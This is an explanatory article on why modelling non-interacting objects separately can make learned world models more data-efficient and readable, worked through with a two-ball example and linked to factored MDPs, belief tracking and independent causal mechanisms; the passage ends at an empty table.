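# Independent mechanisms in learning: when modelling objects separately makes prediction and representation easier

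## Scenes, states and models that predict

If two objects do not affect each other, one can predict the future of each without looking at the other. Many machine learning researchers therefore argue that a system that learns to predict a scene should keep a separate model for each such object, because it will then need less data and form a clearer internal representation of what it has observed. This matters most for systems that learn from video or by acting in the world, such as robots. They receive pixels rather than a list of objects, so any division into objects has to come from training or from how an engineer built the system.

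Whether the conclusion follows depends on what a few ordinary-looking words mean, and a small example helps to fix them.

### Two balls, two lanes, one camera

A table has two straight lanes separated by a wall, with ball A in one lane and ball B in the other. Each lane has ten marked positions. Every second, each ball either rolls forward one position, with probability 0.8, or stays where it is, with probability 0.2, whatever the other ball does. A ball that rolls past position ten drops into a chute and comes back at position one. A camera above the table takes a picture every second.

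The state of a scene is everything about it at one moment that affects what happens next. On this table, the state is a pair of numbers, the positions of A and B, so there are 10 × 10 = 100 possible states. The balls' colour is not part of the state because it doesn't affect where they go. If we removed the chute and let the balls bounce back from the ends of their lanes, the state would also have to include each ball's direction, because a ball at five could be moving to six or to four.

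The transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state. With A at three and B at seven, both balls roll on with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, only A rolls with probability 0.16, only B rolls with probability 0.16, and both stick with probability 0.04. Often the next state also depends on an action. If an operator can pull a brake on either lane, the action is the choice of which brakes to pull. The notation for this rule is P(next state | state, action), where the bar means "given".

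A learner usually receives an observation rather than the state itself. Here the observation is the camera's picture, which might be 64 × 64 brightness values, and none of those 4,096 numbers is "the position of A". *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) treats observation as a function from the world to data, such as the camera that steers a robot vacuum cleaner. Such a function can lose information. A single picture of the bouncing balls doesn't show which way they are moving, so the learner has to compare it with the previous picture. For this reason, *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) defines the learner's internal state as a summary of the whole history of observations and actions.

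A model, here, is a procedure that takes a description of the present and outputs a prediction. In a learned model, the adjustable numbers are fitted to recorded examples instead of being set by a programmer who knows the rule. Most learned models of scenes are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic that usually reduce the 4,096 brightness values to a shorter list at some point. This list is the representation, the internal numbers in which the trained model encodes what it has observed. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites an early system that compressed 64 × 64 pictures into 32 numbers. Two numbers would be enough for the balls, but ordinary training doesn't require a network to put A's position in one number and B's in another, and it may spread both over all 32.

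A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, often given an action. In the usual design, as Zidan and colleagues describe it, an encoder turns the picture into a representation, a transition predictor turns that representation and the action into the next representation, and an optional decoder turns the result back into a picture. The decoder is optional because a world model need not reproduce every detail of the scene, such as the grain of the table top. Which details it must keep depends on its use. A model trained on footage in which nobody touches the brakes may predict the balls' motion perfectly and still have no basis for predicting what a brake does. This is an instance of Kim's more general point that passive prediction is not enough to determine what would happen under other actions.

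Li and colleagues use "world model" in a narrower sense, to mean a simplified state of the world that a simple function can read off from a network's internal numbers. They do not infer from a network's accuracy that it has a world model. They point out that a look-up table could predict tic-tac-toe boards without error, and that it would not be useful to say such a program has a model of the game.

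### Independence and conditional independence

Two quantities are statistically independent when learning the value of one doesn't change the probabilities for the other. In symbols, P(X and Y) = P(X) × P(Y) for all their values. Suppose the camera switches on long after the balls have started rolling, so that each ball is equally likely to be at any of its ten positions. The chance of finding A at three is 0.1, the chance of finding B at seven is 0.1, and the chance of both is 0.01, the product of the two.

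If the operator oils the lanes so that no ball ever sticks, and releases both balls from position one at the same instant, they always stay level. The chance of finding A at three and B at seven is zero, and anyone who knows A's position also knows B's. The balls still never touch. Their positions match because of how the operator started them, so a researcher would be wrong to conclude that one ball affects the other.

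X and Y are conditionally independent given a third fact Z if P(X and Y | Z) = P(X | Z) × P(Y | Z). In the sticky version of the example, suppose the operator tosses a coin and starts both balls at position one on heads and at position six on tails. One second later, A is at position two with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and so is B. Both are there with probability 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.32, rather than the 0.16 that independence would give, so a viewer who learns that A is at two should raise the probability for B from 0.4 to 0.8. If the viewer already knows the coin landed heads, each ball is at two with probability 0.8 and both are there with probability 0.64, which is the product, so learning where A is no longer changes the prediction for B. The coin determines the starting positions, so the next positions are conditionally independent given the present state, even though they depend on each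 other when that state is unknown.

Multiplying separate predictions for the two balls can give the wrong prediction for the pair, even when neither ball affects the other. Suppose one motor shakes both lanes, so that in any given second both balls roll or both stick. Each ball still rolls with probability 0.8, and knowing the other's position doesn't help predict its motion, so the separate predictions for A and B remain correct. But the chance that both roll is 0.8, not the 0.64 that multiplying their probabilities gives.

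### The same balls, modelled in two ways

A factorised model keeps a separate representation or transition rule for each object or factor. An entangled model, which researchers also call monolithic or scene-centric, encodes and predicts the whole scene as a single vector or set of features. The simplest versions for the two balls are look-up tables that take positions as input instead of camera images. In the entangled table, each pair of positions has a number from 1 to 100. For example, A at three and B at seven is scene 27.

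| | Factorised model | Entangled model |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in | A's position in one table, B's position in another | One scene number |
| Example | A = 3; B = 7 | Scene 27 |
| Puts out | Two lists of 10 probabilities | One list of 100 probabilities |
| Prediction for the example | A: 0.8 on 4, 0.2 on 3. B: 0.8 on 8, 0.2 on 7 | 0.64 on scene 38, 0.16 on scene 37, 0.16 on scene 28, 0.04 on scene 27 |
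| Rows to learn | 10 + 10 | 100 |

Both models are correct, and multiplying the two short lists gives back the long one. The entangled table can represent any rule, including one by which A stops whenever B reaches seven. The factorised model can't represent that rule, so an engineer who chooses it is assuming that the world contains no such interactions. *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual justification for this assumption, that many objects move independently in most scenarios. The paper also discusses colliding balls, where the assumption fails for an instant and each ball's velocity changes according to the mass, shape and velocity of the other.

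When the input is again a camera image, the entangled model is a network that turns 4,096 brightness values into 32 numbers and predicts the next 32 from them. A factorised model must also first sort the picture into a part for A and a part for B. Many systems do this with slots, a fixed number of vectors each meant to hold one object. Kim writes the representation as a list with one component per object, where each component changes according to its own present value, the values of its neighbours and the action. For the balls in their lanes, the set of neighbours is empty.

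The gap between the two designs widens as the number of objects grows. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transformers learn factored representations* that the number of dimensions grows exponentially with the number of parts in a joint representation but only linearly in a factored one. For two balls with ten possible positions each, the probabilities of every pair of positions take 99 free numbers (the hundredth follows, since they add up to one), while separate probabilities for each ball take 18.

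### Three claims inside one principle

The principle is to learn separate models of things that behave separately. It combines three claims, about data, new combinations and readability, though its advocates tend to present it as a single idea. Any of the three can be true when the others are false.

The data claim is that a model that treats the balls separately needs fewer examples to predict well. This looks obvious in the tables, where there are 20 rows to fill instead of 100, but there has been less support for it on images. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) reviewed the reasons researchers give for building models with object-level parts, from learning on fewer examples to imitating human cognition, and reported "a consistent lack of empirical evidence" that such models learn from fewer examples.

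The claim about new combinations concerns compositional generalisation, the ability to handle familiar parts that appear together for the first time. Suppose the footage often shows A at three and often shows B at seven, but never both at once. Row 27 of the entangled table is then empty, whereas the factorised model has all the data required. Unlike a table, however, a neural network uses the same adjustable numbers for every input, so an entangled network may well fill the gap correctly. Only experiments can settle how large the factorised model's advantage is.

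Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, ran such experiments on computer-generated images. They varied the number of training images and the variety of objects in them independently, then tested models on objects with unseen combinations of properties, such as a blue cube after training on red cubes and blue spheres. Models that represent objects separately did better whenever images, variety or computing power were scarce. Entangled models matched or overtook them only on the easier tests, and only with plenty of all three. This is better evidence than Rubinstein and colleagues had, and it also bears on the data claim. But the experiments tested new combinations of properties within one object, not new arrangements of several familiar objects, which the two lanes would produce.

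A model is readable if a person can look inside it and find out what it has encoded. Kim holds that an undivided state may predict well and yet be difficult to inspect, intervene on or search. This argument rests on how the models are designed, since the paper classifies methods and does not test them. Li and colleagues offer a definition that could be used to test it. A simple function, such as a weighted sum, should recover a meaningful quantity from the model's internal numbers, and no equally simple function should recover it from the raw data. The two balls show why the second condition is needed. With a bright ball on a dark table and a fixed camera, one can weight each pixel of lane A by its position along the lane, add up the brightness, and get ball A's position (up to a constant) directly from the image. Finding A's position inside a network trained on this footage would therefore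 reveal little about what the network had learned.

One of the claims can hold for a model while another fails. The entangled table needs the most data, but it is easy to read because anyone can translate a scene number into two positions. A factorised network can need less data yet encode each ball in sixteen numbers that nobody can interpret. A network with correct separate rules for A and B can still fail on a new combination if no training picture showed the balls side by side and its encoder merges them into one blob.

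### Why objects?

The sum and difference of the two balls' positions describe the state of the table as completely as the positions do, but they do not change independently. If the sum has risen by exactly one, then exactly one ball has rolled, so the difference must have changed too. The transition rule of this scene splits into independent parts for the two balls but not for the sum and difference, which is a reason to model the scene as objects. The reason for expecting the same of scenes in general comes largely from research on human perception.

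Spelke's *Principles of Object Perception* (1990) reviewed a decade of experiments on infants, most of which relied on babies looking longer at what seems new to them. In one set, four-month-olds watched a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block. Once they lost interest, they saw either a whole rod or two pieces with a gap between them. When the visible ends had moved together, the infants looked longer at the two pieces, so they had evidently seen the rod as one object. Whether the ends matched in colour and shape made no difference. In another experiment, infants held two rings under a cloth, one in each hand. Those whose rings moved independently later looked longer at a picture of joined rings, and those whose rings moved rigidly together looked longer at separate ones.

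Spelke drew four principles from results like these. One is that people interpret separated objects as moving independently whenever they can, which is close to the premise about objects that do not affect each other. Spelke (1994) later gave a blunter version, that objects move together if and only if they touch. By this account, if two balls rolled in step on either side of a board that hid the gap between them, an infant would see them as the two ends of one object. Spelke acknowledged that the four principles do not determine the boundary between a horse and its rider.

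Adults continue to represent the world as separate objects. Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021) review evidence that people open a kind of mental file for each object they follow, keep it open while the object is out of sight, and can follow perhaps three or four at once, or up to eight if the objects move slowly. They suggest that dividing the world into objects may let both humans and machines reuse what they have learned and simplify hard inferences, but the human data do not test this.

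In *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination*, Balaban and Ullman (2025) report nine experiments with 313 people, who watched animated objects and then had to continue the motion in their heads. Participants were accurate with one object. With two, a model that simulates one object at a time fitted their answers best, and strong cues to group the objects reduced the effect without removing it. Ullman told the *Harvard Gazette* that paying people for correct answers did not help (*Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination*, 2025). These results suggest that the unit people simulate is the single object, and that keeping objects separate does not let people simulate two at once. A computer with two small models need not have this limit.

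Perception researchers also distinguish things from stuff, the textures and materials that people perceive as a mass without picking out individuals. Kim lists cluttered scenes, deformable objects and fluids as the corresponding difficult cases for machines. If the two lanes were filled with water, the table would still have a state and a transition rule, but there would no longer be an obvious number of objects to model separately.

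## Why objects that do not interact can be predicted separately

Write s1 and s2 for the present states of two objects, and s1′ and s2′ for their states one step later. The objects do not interact if, for all values of the four,

P(s1′, s2′ | s1, s2) = P1(s1′ | s1) × P2(s2′ | s2).

P1 and P2 are the objects' own transition rules. The equation requires that each object's next state depend on its own present state and not on the other's, and that the two next states be independent of each other once the present state is fixed. The balls in their lanes satisfy it, except when one motor shakes both lanes and makes both balls roll or both stick.

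If someone can act on the objects, each object's rule also takes an action as input. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) define independent transitions in this way in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, for two robots on a grid where the probability that a robot's step succeeds depends only on its own position and action. The robots are no longer independent if both can push the same obstacle from opposite sides, because where each ends up then depends on what the other does.

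### Forecasts of any length

The equation covers one second, but the separation also holds for forecasts of any length. Let P1^t(x | s1) be the probability that ball A is at position x after t seconds if it starts at s1, and define P2^t(y | s2) the same way for ball B. The claim is that, for every t, the chance of finding A at x and B at y after t seconds is P1^t(x | s1) × P2^t(y | s2).

For one second this is the definition. Suppose it holds for t seconds. To reach x and y one second later, the balls must pass through some pair of positions u and v at time t, so the chance is the sum, over all pairs u and v, of

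P1^t(u | s1) × P2^t(v | s2) × P1(x | u) × P2(y | v).

Two of these factors contain only u and the other two contain only v. The double sum therefore splits into a product of two single sums:

[Σ over u of P1^t(u | s1) × P1(x | u)] × [Σ over v of P2^t(v | s2) × P2(y | v)].

The left bracket is A's chance of being at x after t + 1 seconds, and the right bracket is B's chance of being at y. The claim thus holds for t + 1 whenever it holds for t, and so for every length of time. Summing the right bracket over all of B's positions gives one, since B must be somewhere. This leaves a forecast for A that uses only A's starting position and A's rule.

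If A starts at three and B at seven, then after two seconds A is at four with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and B is at eight with the same probability. The chance of both is 0.32 × 0.32 = 0.1024. The entangled table gives the same answer but takes more work, because we have to add up four routes through the intermediate scenes, each with probability 0.0256.

A forecast for A alone does not need the full equation. Even with the motor running, that forecast stays correct however far ahead it goes, and only forecasts for the pair go wrong.

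Even when objects can be predicted separately, decisions about them may have to be made together. Goldman and Zilberstein's robots move independently, but their task is to meet as soon as possible, so the best step for one depends on where the other is. The problem splits into independent problems, one for each robot, only under further conditions, including that the reward is the sum of the robots' individual rewards.

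### What a learner has to estimate

A learner given no information about the rule must estimate, for each present state, the probability of every next state. Three balls with ten positions each have 1,000 joint states. Each row of the joint table holds 1,000 probabilities that add up to one, so it has 999 free numbers, and the whole table has 999,000. A table for one ball has ten rows with nine free numbers each, so three separate tables have 270 in total. If the balls share one rule, a single table with 90 free numbers is enough for all three.

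| Balls | One joint table | One table per ball | One shared table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 9,900 | 180 | 90 |
| 3 | 999,000 | 270 | 90 |
| 4 | 99,990,000 | 360 | 90 |

Objects that do not interact need not follow the same rule. For example, a heavy ball and a light one in separate lanes do not interact, but they may well stick at different rates.

Separate tables also need less data. Suppose the learner needs at least 100 observations of every row in its table. Each second of film adds one observation to one of the joint table's 1,000 rows, so the film must last at least 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. With separate tables, each second adds one observation to every ball's table, so 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes) can be enough. With one table shared by all the balls, each second adds three observations, so six minutes can be enough.

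A learner that studied the three balls one after another would need three times as long as one that watched them together. Lu, Shi and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result in *Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization*. They show that using each observation to learn about several parts at once reduces the data needed, in favourable cases, from the sum of the parts' sizes to the size of the largest part.

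When separate estimates are multiplied, their errors add up. With k parts, each estimate must be about k times as accurate, which takes about k² times the data. *MoCoDA* (Pitis, Creager and colleagues, 2022) includes this k² factor in a bound on the number of observed transitions that guarantees a given accuracy. For S joint states without actions, the bound grows with S² if the learner treats the scene as a whole, and with k² × S^(2/k) if it learns k equal parts that never interact. For the three balls, these are 1,000,000 and 9 × 100 = 900, before multiplying by a further factor that is similar for both. With enough balls, the number of transitions required falls below the number of possible scenes, so the factorised model must be able to predict scenes it has never seen.

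Recombining transitions gives another way to count the gain. A k-second film of N balls contains k one-second transitions of each ball. Since the balls do not interact, any combination of their transitions could have happened together, so the film provides k^N valid joint transitions. A twenty-second film of three balls provides 20³ = 8,000, though many of these will be duplicates.

The extra transitions hold no new information about any single ball. If A never passed position six in the film, it never does in the 8,000 either. The extra transitions are still useful to an entangled learner, which has to learn from examples that the balls move independently, an assumption already built into a factorised learner. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (2020) uses such swaps as a training method. If a motor shakes both lanes, the swaps produce events that can't happen,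 such as A rolling while B sticks.

### Theorems for learners that act

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, have proved similar results for learners that choose actions. They usually model the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, a transition rule and rewards. In a factored MDP, the state is a list of variables, and each variable's next value depends on only a few current variables, called its parents. Objects that do not interact are the extreme case, in which each object's only parent is itself. The class also includes systems whose parts affect a few others. *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) uses the example of a production line in which each machine responds only to its direct neighbours.

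Kearns and Koller (1999), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, proved that a learner can come close to the best possible reward after a limited number of actions. That number grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of entries in the small tables, and it does not depend on the number of joint states.

Their algorithm counts how often it has tried each row of each small table, and each action adds to the count of one row in every table. If the current state involves a row it has tried too few times, it picks actions that try that row. When every row for the current state is familiar, it uses the familiar rows to compute one plan for collecting reward and another for reaching an unfamiliar row. Kearns and Koller prove that at least one of these plans will succeed. Because there are few rows, the algorithm soon runs out of unfamiliar ones.

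Osband and Van Roy measure regret, the reward that a learner loses over time compared with an ideal controller. Any method designed to handle every decision process has regret of at least order √(S × A × T) after T steps on some process with S states and A actions. For m independent parts, each with S states and A actions, their methods keep regret to about m × S × √(A × T). With six balls, each with ten positions and a brake on its lane, the general method's regret can reach 8,000 × √T, while theirs stays near 85 × √T, ignoring constants, logarithms and episode length.

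These savings are in experience, not necessarily in computing time. Kearns and Koller assume that a planning procedure is available and count each use of it as a single step. Osband and Van Roy also assume a planner, and point out that finding the best policy can take exponentially long even when the description of the process is short. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) protects learners with little data by guaranteeing a lower limit on a policy's performance after any number of observations. In its experiments, the method needed less data than comparable methods that ignore the structure.

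All of this takes five things for granted:

- The transition rule really does factorise.
- The learner's data show that it does.
- Each observation informs the learner about each ball separately.
- Someone has already divided the scene into balls.
- An entangled learner would not achieve the same economy unaided.

### Rules that factorise only roughly

Pitis and colleagues describe exact factorisation of a whole system as an assumption that rarely holds, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same judgement. Pool balls that are far apart now may collide later, so a rule that can be split into a separate rule for each ball over the next second may not split that way over the next minute.

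Lu and colleagues calculate the error that comes from treating a rule as factorised when it is not, measured as the gap between the true probability of each outcome and the product of the separate probabilities. They trace this error to two causes. The parts' random changes may be linked, as when a motor shakes both lanes, and in that example the product is off by 0.16 for each of the four possible outcomes. Or one part's rule may depend on another part that the model ignores, as when the wall between the lanes is so thin that B slows A a little in passing.

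Their main theorem splits the learner's final error into two parts. One part shrinks as data accumulate. The other is proportional to the gap and remains however much data the learner has. This second part also grows roughly with the square of how far ahead the learner plans, so planning ten times as far ahead makes it about a hundred times larger.

The better model therefore depends on how much data there is. A roughly factorised model has few numbers to estimate, so after an hour of film it can easily predict better than the joint table. With unlimited film the joint table predicts better, since it has no built-in error. Lu and colleagues give the example of a controller that charges and discharges a battery at a wind farm. The wind has some influence on the price of electricity, but much less than the previous price does. They leave that link out and model wind, price and battery charge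 separately, accepting a small permanent error in return for a much smaller learning problem.

### Data that hide the rule

A transition rule doesn't depend on how often each current state occurs. A factorised rule therefore stays factorised even when the objects' starting positions are correlated, but a learner may then be unable to tell that it is factorised.

The film of the oiled lanes shows only ten of the 100 joint states, because the balls always stay level. "A moves to one past A's present position" and "A moves to one past B's present position" therefore predict it equally well, but a learner that picked the second rule would fail as soon as the operator released the balls at different times. A factorised model can't make this mistake, because the part that predicts A never receives B's position. Its tables are also complete after one lap, when 90 rows of the joint table are still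 empty.

A learner's own behaviour can create the same problem. *Learning Causal Dynamics Models in Object-Oriented Environments* (2024) describes an agent that holds its speed close to one unit per step. If it starts at zero, its position nearly equals the time on the clock. A dense model, which predicts every variable from all the others, may learn to predict position from the clock, and it will make serious errors once the agent changes speed. According to *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (2022), even models that keep only a few dependencies can keep the wrong ones if nothing in their training singles out causes.

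An operator's choices can make independent balls look as if they interact. Suppose the operator brakes lane A whenever B reaches seven. Anyone who watches the film without seeing the brakes will conclude that A stops when B is at seven, which is true of the film. The rule for predicting the next scene still factorises if it takes the brakes as an input, but not if it uses only the current scene. A long forecast for A now also needs B's position. The learner therefore has to record actions along with states. It also needs varied actions, which is why *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends collecting data with many different policies.

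### Observations that mix the objects

Even a learner that knows the exact rule may be unable to track the balls separately if each observation depends on both. Suppose each lane has only two positions, 0 and 1, and each ball switches position with probability 0.2 every second, independently of the other. At the start, all four arrangements are equally likely. The learner no longer has a camera and sees only a counter that displays the sum of the two positions.

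If the counter shows 0 or 2, both positions are certain. If it shows 1, one ball is at 0 and the other is at 1, but the viewer cannot tell which is which. The viewer should then give probability 0.5 to "A at 0, B at 1", 0.5 to "A at 1, B at 0", and 0 to the other two arrangements. Each ball on its own is equally likely to be at either position, so multiplying the separate probabilities gives 0.25 to all four arrangements, including the two that are impossible when the counter shows 1.

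So the correct belief is not a product of separate beliefs about A and B, although the balls have never affected each other. If the viewer now sees B at 0, A must be at 1, but a separate tracker for A that ignores B would still give that a chance of one half. This problem doesn't arise while the camera is working, because the pixels of lane A depend only on A. It could return if a camera mounted at the side shows identical balls at three and seven but not which lane is nearer. There are then two possible arrangements, and separate beliefs about A and B cannot rule out both balls being at the same position.

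Goldman and Zilberstein define independent observations as a separate condition from independent transitions. In their example, two robots carrying flashlights move independently, but whether one robot's light is on affects what the other can see.

Tracking the balls separately gives badly wrong predictions at first but nearly right ones soon afterwards, because the balls' random switching weakens the link between them. In the example, someone who sees B at 0 one second after the counter showed 1 should put A at 1 with probability 0.68. If they see B at 0 after two seconds instead, the probability is 0.56.

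Boyen and Koller (1998) proved a theorem about this fading in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*. Unless a system's parts are completely independent, the correct belief about the system soon links every part with every other, even if few parts affect each other directly, and observations speed this up. To avoid these links, Boyen and Koller replace the belief after each step with the product of the separate beliefs about the parts, and continue from that product.

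Each replacement adds an error of at most ε. Before the next replacement, randomness in the system brings the true and approximate beliefs closer together, leaving at most a fraction 1 − γ of the earlier error. The total error is then at most ε + (1 − γ)ε + (1 − γ)²ε and so on, which never exceeds ε/γ no matter how long tracking continues. This bound applies to the average over possible observations, so an unlikely observation can still cause a large temporary error.

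The number γ measures how quickly the system forgets its past. It is calculated from the two present states whose next-state probabilities overlap least. For each possible next state, we take the smaller of the two probabilities, then add these up. A ball stays where it is with probability 0.8 and moves between 0 and 1 with probability 0.2, so the overlap is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Boyen and Koller measure error as relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. When the counter shows 1, the error from multiplying the separate beliefs is 0.69. By the theorem, the error a second later is at most 0.42, and it is in fact 0.07.

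Systems without randomness do not have this benefit. If the two balls never switched, γ would be zero, and separate beliefs would stay as wrong as they were at the start. Links between the parts also weaken the guarantee, most of all when one part influences many others, because they all then contain information about its past.

In practice the method did far better than the guarantee. Boyen and Koller tried it on a model of freeway traffic with ten variables in two weakly connected groups of five. Tracking the two groups separately was 15 times as fast as exact calculation, and the average error was 0.0006.

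### Knowing where to divide

In the same freeway model, splitting the ten variables into groups of three, three and four without regard to how they were connected raised the average error to 0.13, about 200 times the error with the two good groups. Splitting those two groups into smaller ones gave an error of 0.015. Boyen and Koller could choose a good division because they already had the model. A learner without it would have to search among the 115,975 ways to group ten variables.

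The theorems on factored decision processes assume that this difficulty has already been solved. Osband and Van Roy's methods and Kearns and Koller's method all require the list of parents in advance. Kearns and Koller justify this by arguing that people often understand a domain well enough to draw the connections, even if they can't supply the numbers. They call learning the connections from experience the most intriguing problem they leave open. Later researchers have worked on this problem, called structure learning, but they usually start with a list of meaningful variables. A learner that receives only pictures has no such list, and if it described the two balls by the sum and difference of their positions, it would find no variables that it could predict separately.

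### Whether an entangled network finds the structure anyway

The counts above compare tables. A neural network can apply what it learns in one scene to others, so it might learn that the balls are independent and need no more data than a factorised model. The counting argument would then have little bearing on networks.

*Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) analyses modular networks, which add together the outputs of several smaller networks that each receive a low-dimensional summary of the input. The paper's theory predicts that the number of training examples an undivided network needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the input varies. It also predicts that the number a modular network needs does not depend on those dimensions, provided that the task is itself a sum of parts that each depend on a low-dimensional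 summary, and that these summaries stay small as the input grows.

To get exact formulas, the theory treats a network's output as a weighted sum of fixed features, a simplification that doesn't hold for real networks. It also gives the undivided network a general task rather than one made of separate parts, so the theory alone can't establish that such a network would fail to find a division when the task has one.

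Their experiments address this more directly. The first task was to predict a sum of separate functions, each a mixture of sine waves along one direction in the input space. The number of examples that non-modular networks needed grew roughly exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so these networks evidently did not exploit the structure. A modular network with ordinary training did even worse. It had more than enough modules but did not learn the right direction for each one.

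The modular design helped only after the researchers added a step before training to search for the directions that let the modules fit the data with the smallest parameters. With that step, the modules matched the true parts of the task, and the network needed fewer examples than either alternative. The number of examples it needed still grew with the number of dimensions, contrary to the theory, and the researchers attribute this to the difficulty of training modular networks.

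In a second task, each input was a row of small photographs and the network had to classify all of them, which resembles predicting several balls that do not interact. Boopathy and colleagues tested it on rows of six whose combination of classes had never occurred in training. Undivided networks classified 42.56 percent of the photographs correctly, modular ones 45.26 percent, and modular ones with the extra step 49.90 percent, where guessing would give about 10 percent. The gain is modest. All the modules used the same adjustable numbers, much as balls can share one rule, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from dividing the task and how much from sharing those numbers.

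A network's accuracy on data like its training data is a poor guide to whether it has learned the structure of its task. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), networks learned tasks built from separate functions. Several designs did about as well as a modular one on inputs like those in training, but much worse than it on inputs outside that range. Other networks seem to need less help finding the structure. Shai and colleagues found that transformers, the design behind most language models, learn separate representations of independent parts without being built to.

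## Independent causal mechanisms, and how they differ from non-interaction

Engineers often justify building models out of separate parts by the principle of independent causal mechanisms. A mechanism is the rule by which causes produce one part of the world. Under this principle, changing one mechanism does not alter the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others. The principle differs from non-interaction, which is a claim about objects rather than rules, and either can be true when the other is false.

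### One term for each effect

Suppose the operator of lane A has the brake on in half of all seconds, and the ball rolls with probability 0.8 when the brake is off and 0.2 when it is on. The brake is the cause and the rolling is the effect, so we can write the probability of any combination of the two as

P(brake, roll) = P(brake) × P(roll | brake).

In P(brake) × P(roll | brake), the first term describes the operator and the second describes the lane. We can also write the joint probability in the reverse order, as P(roll) × P(brake | roll). Both versions have three free numbers and make the same predictions, so we can't choose between them using film of this operator, however much we have.

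The difference appears when a new operator takes over, who has the brake on only a fifth of the time.

| | First operator | New operator |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal order** | | |
| Brake on | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Ball rolls, given brake off | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Ball rolls, given brake on | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Reverse order** | | |
| Ball rolls | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| Brake on, given that the ball rolls | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Brake on, given that the ball stays | 0.8 | 0.5 |

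The lane is unchanged, and so are the numbers that describe it in the causal order. A learner that had stored the film in the reverse order would have to relearn everything.

With more variables, we draw an arrow from each direct cause, or parent, to its effect. If the arrows form no loops, the joint probability is a product with one term for each variable:

P(x1, …, xn) = P(x1 | parents of x1) × … × P(xn | parents of xn).

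The list of variables must include every common cause of any two of them. If one motor shakes both lanes, for example, the motor has to be on the list.

In a causal graph of two balls in separate lanes, one arrow runs from ball A's current position to its next position, and another runs from B's current position to its next. Non-interaction means that no arrow crosses between the lanes and no hidden motor drives both balls. The principle of independent mechanisms concerns two questions that non-interaction leaves open: whether the two arrows' rules resemble each other, and whether one rule could be changed without changing the other.

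### From autonomy to description length

The idea began in economics, where Ragnar Frisch and Trygve Haavelmo in the 1940s called a relation autonomous if it would still hold after other relations in the economy changed. They needed such relations because a government can't forecast the effect of a new tax with an equation that stops holding once the tax is introduced. Leonid Hurwicz pointed out in 1962 that whether an equation counts as structural depends on which changes one considers. The computer scientist Judea Pearl later applied the idea to directed graphs. In his account, each variable together with its parents represents a stable physical mechanism that could conceivably be changed without changing the others.

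All of this concerns what happens when something changes. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, asked what the principle implies when nothing does, and answered in terms of description length. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest computer program that prints x. Two descriptions are algorithmically independent if the shortest program for both is as long as the two shortest programs together, so that knowing one doesn't help to compress the other. Janzing and Schölkopf accept a causal graph only if its terms are independent in this sense:

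K(P(x1, …, xn)) = K(P(x1 | parents of x1)) + … + K(P(xn | parents of xn)),

up to a constant that depends on the programming language. If no graph passes, they suspect a hidden common cause, a loop, or a bias in how someone selected the data.

Their main example can be applied to the lanes. Suppose a lever sets lane A to steep or gentle, each half of the time. A run takes 8 seconds on average when the lane is steep and 12 when it is gentle, with a bell-shaped spread of 1 second in both cases. In the causal order, the rule for the times needs three numbers: the midpoint (10), half the gap (2) and the spread (1). In the reverse order, we first describe the overall distribution of times, which has two humps and needs the same three numbers. We then describe the probability of each lever setting given a time, which is an S-shaped curve. Its centre is the midpoint, and its steepness is proportional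 to half the gap divided by the square of the spread. The curve therefore repeats information that is already in the distribution of times.

That repetition would be a strange coincidence if the times produced the lever settings. If the S-curve had been set separately, with its centre at 11, say, the combined data would no longer consist of two bell shapes. Janzing and Schölkopf therefore reject the reverse order without comparing it with the causal one. A test of statistical independence could not have shown which order is causal, since the lever and the times are dependent in either direction.

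Nobody can compute K in general, and a true probability might take infinitely many digits to write down, so practical methods replace K with cruder measures of complexity. *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) restates the resulting rule, which is to choose the factorisation with the smallest total complexity. Janzing and Schölkopf prove that, with two variables, the terms of one order can take at most twice as long to describe as those of the other. They later made independent mechanisms the foundation of a textbook on causal inference, written with Jonas Peters. The principle is an assumption about the world, and it can fail when evolution or an engineer has tuned the parts of a system to each other.

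### Two principles under one name

Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, argue that the principle of independent causal mechanisms is really two principles. The interventional version is that intervening on one mechanism doesn't affect the others. The statistical version is that mechanisms behave as if each had been drawn separately from a pool of possible ones, so data about one don't help anyone learn another.

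Causal reasoning requires the interventional version. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, explain that structural equation models represent an action by replacing the equation for the variable acted on and keeping the others. If a change of operator also altered the lane in some unknown way, we could not use the old film to predict what happens next. The statistical version is more of a working assumption, and Lange and Kording doubt that it is always useful, even if true in some metaphysical sense.

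Each version can come apart from non-interaction, as four small cases show.

| Case | Do the objects interact? | Can one mechanism change alone? | Does one mechanism inform about another? |
|---|---|---|---|
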